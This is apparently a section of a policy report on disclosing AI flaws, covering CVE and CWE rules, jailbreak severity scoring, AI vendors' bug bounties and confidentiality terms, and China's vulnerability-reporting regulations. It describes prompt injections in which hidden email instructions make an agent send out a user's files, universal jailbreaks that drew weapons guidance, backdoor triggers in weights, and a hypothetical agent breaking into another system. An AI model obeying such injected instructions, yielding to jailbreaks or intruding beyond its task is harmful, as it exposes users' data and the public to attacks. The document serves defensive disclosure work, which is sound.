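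Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past a defence that is generally known to be imperfect should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation error. The rule doesn't mention jailbreaks, but it fits most of them, because developers openly accept that some will get through. If people come to agree that a new kind of problem resembles a vulnerability, the programme must consider updating its rules.

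Applied to the five cases, the rules give these likely results:

| Case | CVE identifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: universal jailbreak | Probably not | It gets past an imperfect safeguard. A coding error that let requests skip the safeguard entirely could qualify. |
| B: prompt injection that steals files | Yes | An outsider can take a user's private data, as in EchoLeak. |
| C: hidden trigger in weights | Possibly | An authority may accept a product that someone has modified to make it malicious. It must refuse general-purpose malicious code, so the result may depend on who planted the trigger and why. |
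| D: bug in agent-connecting software | Yes | An outsider can run commands on the user's machine. |
| E: agent breaks into another system | Doubtful for the agent's behaviour | Nobody exploited the agent. The hole it used can qualify if it lies in a publicly available product. |

Flaws in a model that a developer has never released should not normally receive an identifier, however serious they are.

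The rules for shared flaws fit AI less well. Products that contain the same faulty code share one identifier. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functions, they get separate identifiers if those functions can be used safely and share one if they can't. It is debatable whether a language model can safely read strangers' text. If it can't, a strict reading of the rules would put a vast number of prompt injections under a single identifier, and customers would learn very little from it. However, an authority that is uncertain should assign separate identifiers.

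A product's maker has considerable influence over the decision, because the authority most closely connected to the product, often the maker itself, gets to decide first. If that authority concludes that an unpublished flaw is not a vulnerability, the finder has to start a dispute. Once the flaw is public, if the authority refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide instead. A finder can therefore get a second opinion more easily after publication than before it, even though the system encourages people to report privately first.

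### The weakness category for prompt injection

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies types of mistake, whereas CVE identifies particular vulnerabilities. For example, EchoLeak is one vulnerability, and prompt injection is a type that covers many. A CVE record must normally give the vulnerability's type or cause, preferably using a CWE category.

The category for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build a prompt from outside input without making that input safe. According to the entry, a different category might fit better if the main problem is a jailbreak, or if the product used third-party material it should not have trusted. Hidden instructions in a stranger's email can fall under that second exception. A count of CWE-1427 records may therefore miss many of the prompt injections that worry companies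 most.

The category's name also suggests a remedy that may not exist. If David C is right that prompt injection has no complete fix, a product maker can follow the category's advice and still be vulnerable.

### Scoring how severe a jailbreak is

Security teams usually rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much confidentiality, integrity or availability the victim loses. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 because an outsider could take confidential data over the internet without the victim doing anything.

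CVSS gives strange results for jailbreaks. If a user gets a chatbot to explain how to attack a power station, the chatbot's own system has lost no data and is still running normally, so the base score is zero. A scorer could count the damage to the power station instead, but would have to guess whether the user will attack it and whether the explanation would work. CVSS also doesn't measure whether the user could have got the same help from a textbook or another model.

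This leaves developers to set their own standards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers often grade jailbreaks by unpublished rules and have an incentive to understate their severity, since a serious jailbreak embarrasses a company that has promoted its safeguards. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that a common standard is especially important because jailbreaks will never be completely eliminated, so organisations have to choose which ones to deal with first.

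The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 prompted an attempt at such a standard. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI in cyber defence. It published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, in July.

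The framework has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the results:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. If the answer is nowhere, the scoring stops at CJS-0.
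- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero here.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. One that works on the first try scores higher than one that needs skilled prompting and many retries.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted finder has kept confidential gets zero.

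The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others, but cannot lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a harmless database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

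A jailbreak's severity level can change even if the model does not. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

Measuring capability gain this way makes sense for a single jailbreak, but because the comparison includes other companies' models, each developer's jailbreaks look less serious as its competitors' models become more capable or easier to misuse. Under the discoverability criterion, a finder who keeps quiet also lowers the score, which could make the developer feel less urgency to fix the flaw. The framework covers only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that gives instructions for a biological weapon needs a different scale.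 Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to work together in that area too.

The framework would probably have favoured Anthropic in the dispute that led to it. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the jailbreak added almost no capability and would score around CJS-0. That is a good argument against treating it as an emergency, but Anthropic, which was accused of having a weak safeguard, ran the tests and led the drafting of the scale. Scores on a shared scale will be more convincing when someone other than the developer assigns them.

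For case A, calling the jailbreak "universal" therefore doesn't establish how severe it is. A finder should report which kinds of harmful request the jailbreak worked on, how often it worked, how much skill it took, and whether other models gave the same help without a jailbreak.

### The US database stops analysing every entry

A CVE record can be brief, and many security teams have relied on the US National Vulnerability Database, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to fill in the rest. NIST aimed to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every entry. In 2025 it analysed nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year, but it could not keep up with submissions, which had risen by 263% since 2020. It ended the policy on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026).

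According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), NIST now gives priority to vulnerabilities that CISA knows attackers have exploited, those that affect federal systems, and those in software the government has designated as critical. The database still lists everything else, but NIST has not scheduled it for analysis. NIST has also moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 into this unscheduled group. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one, though anyone can email to ask for a score or an analysis.

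The change matters for AI products because many are new and come from small developers. Suppose case D's bug is in a free tool that thousands of programmers use to connect agents to their files. Unless attackers exploit the bug or it falls into one of the government groups, NIST may never analyse it. Users would then depend on the numbering authority's severity score, and that authority may be the tool's own maker. A finder can help by including the affected versions and a severity score, with reasons, in the original report.

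Automated scoring may fill part of the gap. GCVE (2026), a rival identifier scheme, promotes a model that estimates severity from a written description and is right about 83% of the time. But the model was trained on more than 600,000 past vulnerability records, presumably few of which involved AI agents, so it may do worse on prompt injections. NIST is also developing an AI tool to help with analysis. Its *Shaping the NVD for the Future* invited suggestions for the database until 13 October 2026.

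## Choosing a vendor channel or a bug bounty

After identifying the kind of flaw, the finder has to decide whom to tell. The developer is usually the first choice, because only the developer can change a hosted model. Some developers publish only a contact address for security problems. Others run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which explains what outsiders may test and how to report flaws but pays nothing. A bug bounty pays, but usually has more conditions. Companies often accept reports of one kind of AI flaw and refuse another, so a finder may know who made a model and still have nowhere suitable to send the report.

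### What AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues provide the fullest evidence. They took product lists in nine AI categories from the market research company Gartner and merged entries from the same company, which left 264 vendors. They looked for each vendor's policy in security.txt files (a standard place for a website to list its security contacts), on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, through web searches, and on the vendor's own site.

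The researchers found disclosure policies at 168 of 264 vendors. About 40% of all the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had an unpaid programme, and 8% gave little more than an email address. The researchers found no reporting channel for the other 96 vendors (36%). They may have missed a few, but they checked at least three places for each company, and most finders would give up sooner.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each one by theme. Two of them first labelled the same 100 passages separately and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (a measure that allows for agreement by chance, where 1 is perfect). One researcher then labelled the rest. They also counted how many policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw:

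| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident but false output) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

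Two of the paper's percentages vary between pages. Its summary gives 17% for hallucination, the result of dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of by all seven policies. The paper also gives both 42% and 45% for harmful output, and the counts support 45%.

These percentages are based on few companies. If two of the eight companies that excluded jailbreaks had accepted them, the acceptance rate would have been 45% instead of 27%. The percentages also leave out every company whose policy doesn't mention the flaw. The three that expressly accepted jailbreaks were about 1% of the whole sample.

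Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors (17%) proactive because their policies specify which AI flaws they accept or offer another route for reporting them. Another 115 (44%) are silent, with policies that don't address AI. The remaining 103 (39%) are restrictive, comprising the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright. "Proactive" is a generous label, since the group includes Google, which excludes jailbreaks from its security programme, and OpenAI, which at the time sent AI safety problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.

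A company whose disclosure policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did not mention them, yet Cursor has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Huawei's policy did not mention them either, and a finder could not tell from it whether the company would accept a report about one of its models. A Chinese developer may also have to pass a vulnerability report to the government, regardless of its own terms.

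The study also compared the policies with about 320 publicly reported incidents involving these companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a data theft, so the incident figures probably exaggerate the gap. Still, someone who finds that a hiring tool scores women lower will usually struggle to report it through a security programme.

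### Terms at the largest developers

The policies in the study date from August 2025 or earlier, and some of the largest developers have since added channels. OpenAI now has three programmes. Its security bounty, which began in April 2023, covers ordinary vulnerabilities and had rewarded 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Its safety bounty accepts reports of AI problems that could cause real harm, even if they are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules, with some additions, and pays up to $7,500.

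OpenAI's third programme is private and pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards. Earlier rounds covered one model and had closing dates. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. People can apply at any time, but those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic also divides reports three ways. Its public bounty covers its infrastructure and code, a closed programme covers jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an open channel covers jailbreaks that make Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks.

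| Channel | What it accepts | Payment | What the finder may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | Details only after a fix, on an agreed date |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Prompt injection against agents and other harmful agent behaviour; not jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 | As for the security bounty |
| OpenAI bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks, from approved applicants | $50,000 | Nothing that the non-disclosure agreement covers |
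| Anthropic security bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code; not jailbreaks | Yes | Nothing until Anthropic confirms in writing, but similar flaws in other companies' services are exempt |
| Anthropic weapons programme | Jailbreaks, from approved applicants | Yes | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | None | Findings once the timing is agreed; other affected developers may be told |

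Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's security bounty guarantees a publication date. OpenAI (2025) asks finders to keep details private while it works on a fix and agrees a timetable with them afterwards. When the bounty began, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Anthropic says it supports the right to publish, but it asks finders not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until they have its written confirmation. Meanwhile, it may share the report with third parties if that helps to fix the problem.

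Anthropic's bounty also excludes anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions. Its safe harbour applies only if Anthropic decides that the finder acted in good faith. A safe harbour is still worth having, and Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not.

Three other large developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Their programmes concentrate on familiar security problems, such as flaws that let someone steal company data or get into another user's account. Meta also excluded AI problems that a finder could not reproduce consistently, in the 2025 policies that Piao and colleagues read.

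Microsoft revised its AI terms more often than any other company in the study, mostly to adjust its rewards. It also published a severity table for AI flaws, so finders could see beforehand how it would judge a report. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that let attackers steal company files, shows that Microsoft accepts prompt injection as a vulnerability when it causes this kind of harm.

### Anthropic's closed and open jailbreak channels

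Two people who find equally serious jailbreaks in Claude could face very different terms. Someone who gets the model to help with a biological weapon applies to the closed programme, signs an agreement, and needs Anthropic's permission to mention the finding to anyone else. Someone who gets Fable 5 to write attack software can report it without applying or signing an agreement. That person isn't paid, but can warn other developers and eventually publish.

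Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Anthropic opened the cyber channel after a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5, so it had a strong reason to show it handled such reports well. Nothing comparable had happened over biological weapons.

Another argument for treating the two subjects differently is safety. Software makers can patch the flaw that attack code exploits, which makes the code much less useful. Nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen in the same way, so a leaked answer could remain dangerous for years. This is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret and to vet the people who try to produce them, but a weaker reason to stop a vetted finder from warning another developer whose model gives the same answers.

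A finder outside Anthropic's closed programme can still report a jailbreak to an email address given in the company's public policy, which asks for enough detail to reproduce it. In an update from May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* also invited reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats found on social media or other public sites. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a finder outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. But the email route is a poor substitute for a bounty programme. It has no stated reward, and since the policy treats jailbreaks as out of scope, it is unclear whether the safe harbour covers the person who reports one.

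### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google keeps jailbreaks out of its security programme, arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and takes long-term work to repair. According to Piao and colleagues, Google also told finders in its policy that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. It prefers to collect reports of them through tools inside its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. Both claims can be true, since a developer may be unable to prevent every jailbreak but still able to block a reported one and others like it. That makes a report useful, even if it does not justify promising a complete fix.

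A better argument for Google is that there may be too many jailbreaks to buy one at a time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. An open bounty on such models could pay repeatedly for variations on the same trick. OpenAI limits this risk by paying only for jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biosafety challenge, and Anthropic's cyber channel avoids it by paying nothing. Google could do either without promising to reward every jailbreak.

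Google's existing tools, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried, are not much use for a serious report. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track what happens next. A separate form lets users report unlawful content, with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither has a place to explain how the response was produced, which matters because blocking one bad answer does not stop the same text from producing hundreds of others.

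A dedicated address is not always better. The company then called xAI excluded model problems from its bounty and directed people to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

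One unanswered email cannot show how the company treats reports in general, and the company may have fixed the problem without telling him. But a finder who gets no reply cannot tell whether the flaw is fixed, and so cannot judge whether it is safe to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid replying for fear of lawsuits, because a written record that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They acknowledge that disorganisation or an overstretched safety team could also explain the silence.

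Personal contacts help get a report read but give the finder little say over what happens next. Gleave leads FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit that tests unreleased models for many developers and has contacts at others. Even so, in Gleave's experience, companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, choose their own timetable for improving safeguards, and may not act at all.

### What confidentiality agreements protect

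Confidentiality agreements can help prevent misuse of what testers find. A universal jailbreak may be a short piece of text that anyone can copy, and if it leaks before the developer has a defence, people can misuse it the same day. A developer that invites strangers to extract weapons advice from its model also needs some control over what they do with the answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept these reasons and would let agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs.

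They object to how much else the agreements cover. Under the 2025 terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, the agreement covered every prompt, model response, finding and message. The agreement for Anthropic's closed programme covers jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Under terms like these, a participant has no clear right to warn a second developer whose chatbot is vulnerable to the same prompt, and could have to ask the first company for permission to say that a rival product gives out weapons advice.

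The public loses information too. If every finding is secret, outsiders cannot tell how many universal jailbreaks a model has had or how long the developer took to fix them. A company can then advertise that its safeguards withstood outside testing, and the people who know otherwise cannot contradict it.

The agreements may also drive away the finders developers most need. Commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 silenced participants and gave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One who was interested in this kind of testing called the agreement a lot to ask. Forum comments cannot show how many qualified people stay away, but Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has similarly asked why anyone would sign an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. Some jailbreakers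 publish on X instead, which the agreements are supposed to prevent.

AI developers keep more freedom for themselves when they find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* says the company will generally not take part in bug bounties and may sometimes disclose a flaw to third parties, including the public, without the vendor's consent. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic normally aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for the most serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, or after a patch. The comparison is imperfect because these policies concern ordinary software, whose users often need the details to protect themselves. But both companies evidently recognize that a vendor should not have an unlimited veto over disclosure, and an outside finder has at least as much reason to worry about one.

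A narrower agreement would meet most of these objections. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that finders be allowed to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions that let finders tell governments and other affected developers. Such an agreement would keep the dangerous text secret, so the developer would mainly give up control over embarrassing news. Developers might reasonably want conditions on how finders contact other companies, because each additional message could leak.

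### AI-written reports and higher rewards

Finders also have to compete for engineers' attention. AI has made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist, but an engineer still has to take the time to check it. Large numbers of false reports therefore delay the valid ones.

The code-hosting platform GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private programme in July 2026 after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Private programmes generally take reports only from people the company has invited. This saves staff time, but it can mean that a newcomer who has found an important flaw must wait behind better-known researchers.

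Anthropic instead requires finders to check every vulnerability and supply a working demonstration, and it may close false or purely theoretical reports that come from AI or automated scanners. This seems fairer than refusing all AI-written reports, because AI tools also find real flaws. When Anthropic reports flaws to others, it aims to have people review the reports first and to send no more than the maintainers can handle. At least one company in the study by Piao and colleagues required finders to disclose any use of AI in writing a report. An honest finder can easily comply, but the rule does little to stop someone sending hundreds of invented bugs.

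Because model outputs are random, a working demonstration is harder to provide. OpenAI's safety bounty therefore requires a prompt injection against an agent to work at least half the time. This threshold filters out flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. An injection that works 40% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

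OpenAI has also tried to attract better reports by paying more for them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of its security bounty's reward ranges for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities more than quadrupled on average in November. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

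OpenAI multiplies the basic reward for high-quality reports, and its five-level loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to finders at the higher levels. It will also fund short campaigns to test new features. It applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a reward and topped up rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days. OpenAI had already raised the maximum reward, before bonuses, from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, as ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported.

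The increase widened the gap between the rewards in OpenAI's programmes. An exceptional security vulnerability can now earn more than 20 times the safety bounty's $7,500 maximum. This gives finders a financial reason to look for conventional bugs, or to present an AI problem as one. OpenAI is unusual in paying less for AI flaws. Of the 33 bounties in the study by Piao and colleagues that published rewards for such flaws, 20 paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more, and only four paid less.

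### Choosing a channel for cases A and B

In case A, the universal jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, the best channel depends on the developer and on what the jailbreak produces. If the chatbot runs on Claude Fable 5 and the jailbreak produces help with cyberattacks, Anthropic's open channel is the obvious choice, because it leaves the finder free to warn others. If the same jailbreak also produces biological advice, the finder can demonstrate it with cyber requests and mention that it works for biology too, without attaching the dangerous answers. Someone with a jailbreak for a newer Claude model should first ask whether the channel covers that model.

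A finder with a biological jailbreak can apply to OpenAI's private bounty and may earn $50,000, but must accept the program's agreement. OpenAI's safety bounty generally excludes other jailbreaks, although the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. The finder's report should therefore show the harm and suggest a fix. A jailbreak that only makes the model swear or repeat what a search engine would find will not qualify.

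The official way to report a flaw in a Google chatbot is through the in-product tools, but a finder who knows someone on the safety team should contact that person too. At SpaceXAI, the finder can use the safety address and keep a dated copy of the report. If one of these companies doesn't reply to a serious report, contacting a coordinator such as CERT/CC is a better next step than posting it on social media.

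The order of reports matters if the jailbreak works on several companies' chatbots. Before signing anything, the finder should ask whether the agreement covers earlier discoveries and whether it allows reports to other developers and governments. Any exception needs to be in writing. If the company refuses, the finder can report through channels that don't require an agreement, but may have to give up the reward. That is a sacrifice for someone who lives on bounties, and it is hard to blame them for taking the money, but the jailbreak does more damage if only one of the affected companies knows about it.

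It is easier to decide where to report Case B, in which hidden instructions make an email agent send out a user's files. The finder should send the report to the company that makes the email product. It should lead with the consequence, that a stranger can take a user's private files, because a report headed "jailbreak" might go to the wrong team or be rejected automatically. If the product maker has no AI terms, its ordinary security contact is still worth trying, as Cursor's example shows.

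If OpenAI makes the agent, its safety bounty covers this attack, provided it works at least half the time. The finder should also propose a remedy, such as making the agent ask the user before it sends a file to a new address. If the theft also depends on a missing permission check in OpenAI's code, the finder should explain that, because the report may belong in the better-paid security bounty. OpenAI can move reports between the two programmes.

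Anthropic's public bounty excludes problems with a model's responses, so the finder needs to show that the product failed. A demonstration that moves a file from one of the finder's test accounts to another does this better than a screenshot of the model agreeing to send it. Anthropic's terms would let the finder report a similar flaw in a competitor's email agent immediately, but the finder would have to wait for written confirmation before publishing the original flaw. It makes sense to ask for a target date in the first message.

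The finder should also ask whether the flaw will get a CVE identifier. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak even though it fixed the flaw on its own servers. OpenAI generally does not reserve identifiers for flaws on its servers, so a flaw that allowed a similar theft through one of its hosted agents could qualify under the CVE rules and still never appear in the catalogue. Other developers and the agent's users might then learn of the flaw only if OpenAI or the finder publishes an account.

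## Reporting under China's rules

A developer in China that receives a vulnerability report may have to share it with the government within two days. The RMSV, the country's 2021 regulations on vulnerabilities in network products, set this deadline for providers to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), whether or not they have a fix. The regulations do not mention AI, and some AI flaws fit them poorly. Other Chinese rules on data, online services and incidents fill some of the gaps.

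### Who the regulations cover

MIIT issued the RMSV jointly with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The rules took effect on 1 September 2021, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists them as still in force. They apply to three groups in mainland China: providers of network products (hardware and software), network operators, and people or organisations that discover, collect or publish vulnerabilities.

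The second group includes most companies because, as the Spanish law firm Garrigues points out, Chinese law treats anyone who owns or manages a network as an operator. A company can belong to several groups. The maker of a downloadable coding agent is a provider because it supplies software and an operator because it runs servers. If its staff look for flaws in other companies' products, it belongs to the third group too.

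The duties differ by group, as Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out for clients of the law firm Han Kun:

| Group | Must | Encouraged to |
|---|---|---|
| Product providers | Keep a channel open for reports and its logs for six months; verify and fix vulnerabilities; report them to MIIT within two days; tell affected users | Reward finders |
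| Network operators | Keep a channel and logs in the same way; verify and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems | – |
| Finders | Obey limits on publishing and on telling people abroad | Tell the provider; report to government platforms |
| Platforms that collect reports | Register with MIIT; keep a channel and logs; prevent leaks | – |

Article 5 requires software suppliers to keep a channel open for vulnerability reports. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel for many AI vendors, and these vendors would probably be breaking Article 5 if they supplied software in China.

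### The two-day report

Article 7 sets out what a provider must do when it discovers or learns of a vulnerability in its product:

1. It must immediately verify the vulnerability and assess how much harm it could do and how widely. If the fault lies in a component from another supplier, it must tell that supplier immediately.
2. It must report to MIIT's vulnerability platform, the NVDB, within two days. The report must give the product's name, model and version, and the vulnerability's technical characteristics, potential harm and scope.
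3. It must fix the vulnerability promptly. If users or downstream manufacturers need to install an update, it must explain the risk and the remedy to them and give any technical help they need.

The regulations require companies to report a vulnerability to MIIT within 48 hours but set no fixed deadline for repairing it. Intrinsec's *China* (2024), a study by a French security company, mistakenly applies the 48-hour limit to the repair as well. Because the report can come before the repair, MIIT will often learn of a flaw while users are still exposed to it. The NVDB passes the information on to a police notification centre and to CNCERT, and some of it may reach intelligence services.

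The regulations are less clear about when the two days begin. It is safer to count from the arrival of a credible report than from confirmation of the flaw, because verification is itself one of the duties that discovery triggers. A developer that needs a week to reproduce a jailbreak might still argue that it does not yet know whether it has a vulnerability. The text also refers to days, not working days, so a developer that gets a convincing report on Friday evening should plan to file by Sunday.

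In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, called this deadline the most troubling part of the law. He understood it to cover all the technical details of a vulnerability. The law's wording is somewhat narrower, because a provider can describe a vulnerability's technical characteristics without attaching working attack code. But the difference is small for a prompt injection, because a useful description of how the attack works may be enough for a skilled reader to write one.

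A provider that fails to fix or report a vulnerability first receives a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or if the failure endangers cybersecurity, Duan and Xie put the fine at 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $74,000), plus up to 100,000 yuan for the manager responsible. Those figures date from 2021, and China has since raised some of its cybersecurity fines.

### Whether operators and researchers must report

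Published accounts disagree about who has to meet the two-day deadline. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese law firm Fangda, says that network operators do. Intrinsec agrees but names a different recipient for the reports, the CNNVD, a database run by an arm of China's Ministry of State Security. *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council report by Cary and Del Rosso (2023), says that the duty covers flaws in products that a company only uses. It adds that researchers who find flaws in other companies' code also seem to have to report them.

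The articles support a narrower reading. Article 7 requires product providers to report vulnerabilities in the products they provide to MIIT's platform within the deadline. Article 8 requires operators to verify and repair vulnerabilities in their own networks, systems and equipment, but not to report them. Article 6 encourages finders to tell the provider, and Article 10 encourages them to report to any of four government platforms, including MIIT's and the CNNVD. So under the RMSV, neither an independent researcher nor a company that is only an operator has to report to MIIT.

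The practical difference is smaller than the legal one. If a researcher tells a Chinese developer about a flaw in its product, the developer has two days to report it to MIIT, so MIIT should learn of the flaw anyway. The researcher can avoid this only by not telling any provider of the product in China. Operators may also have to report under other laws, especially after an incident.

### The Alibaba Cloud case

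The Alibaba Cloud case is the main reason to doubt the narrow reading. In late November 2021 one of the company's engineers privately reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the logging software Log4j, to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. Apache prepared a fix, and the flaw became public around 9 December. MIIT learned of it at about the same time, but not from Alibaba Cloud.

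Later that month, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about cyber threats. The ministry complained that the company had not reported the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud replied that it had followed normal industry practice in telling Apache, had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and would improve its handling of vulnerabilities.

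Cary and Del Rosso cite this case when they suggest that researchers must report flaws in other people's code, but there are two other explanations. First, Alibaba Cloud provided products that could contain Log4j, and Article 7 applies to a provider's own product even if the fault comes from a supplier's component. Second, Alibaba Cloud was a partner of MIIT's platform, and the ministry probably expected more of a partner than of an ordinary company. The penalty fits the second explanation better, because MIIT suspended the partnership and did not publicly impose the fine that the regulations provide for.

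Alibaba Cloud was entitled to tell Apache about the flaw, because the regulations let finders notify the provider of the affected product, even a foreign one. The case shows that a large company may still face consequences for telling a foreign maintainer first and MIIT late, though it does not prove that every finder has to report to MIIT. A Chinese cloud or AI company that finds a serious flaw in shared software now has a strong reason to file with MIIT, even if its lawyers think the regulations don't require it.

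### Limits on publishing

Under the coordinated disclosure customs described earlier, a finder can eventually publish if the developer does nothing. Article 9 of the RMSV removes most of that freedom by barring finders from publishing a vulnerability before the provider has offered a fix or other remedy. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the matter jointly with the provider and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which decide whether to publish and handle any publication themselves.

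This gives considerable power to a provider that ignores reports. If Barton-Cooper had been working in China when xAI sent only an automated reply to his report, and if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, he could not simply have set a deadline and published when it passed. The regulations penalise providers that fail to fix their products, so a finder could complain to MIIT. But the ministry would decide what to do, and the finder would have little means of pressing it.

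Other limits apply even after a fix. A finder must publish a remedy or precaution along with the vulnerability, must not deliberately exaggerate the danger, and must not publish programs or tools made specifically for exploiting it. During major national events, finders need approval from the Ministry of Public Security to publish. They may not publish details of vulnerabilities in systems that operators are currently using.

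That last rule matters a great deal for hosted models. A vulnerability in a router is usually a fault in a product, and finders can discuss it once there is a patch. A chatbot running on its developer's servers is a product too, but it is also an operator's system in daily use. Read literally, the rule would allow a finder to describe the chatbot's flaw in general terms but not to give details while the flaw still exists. The rule should no longer apply once the developer has removed the flaw, but that is an inference, and a cautious finder would get the developer's agreement before publishing details.

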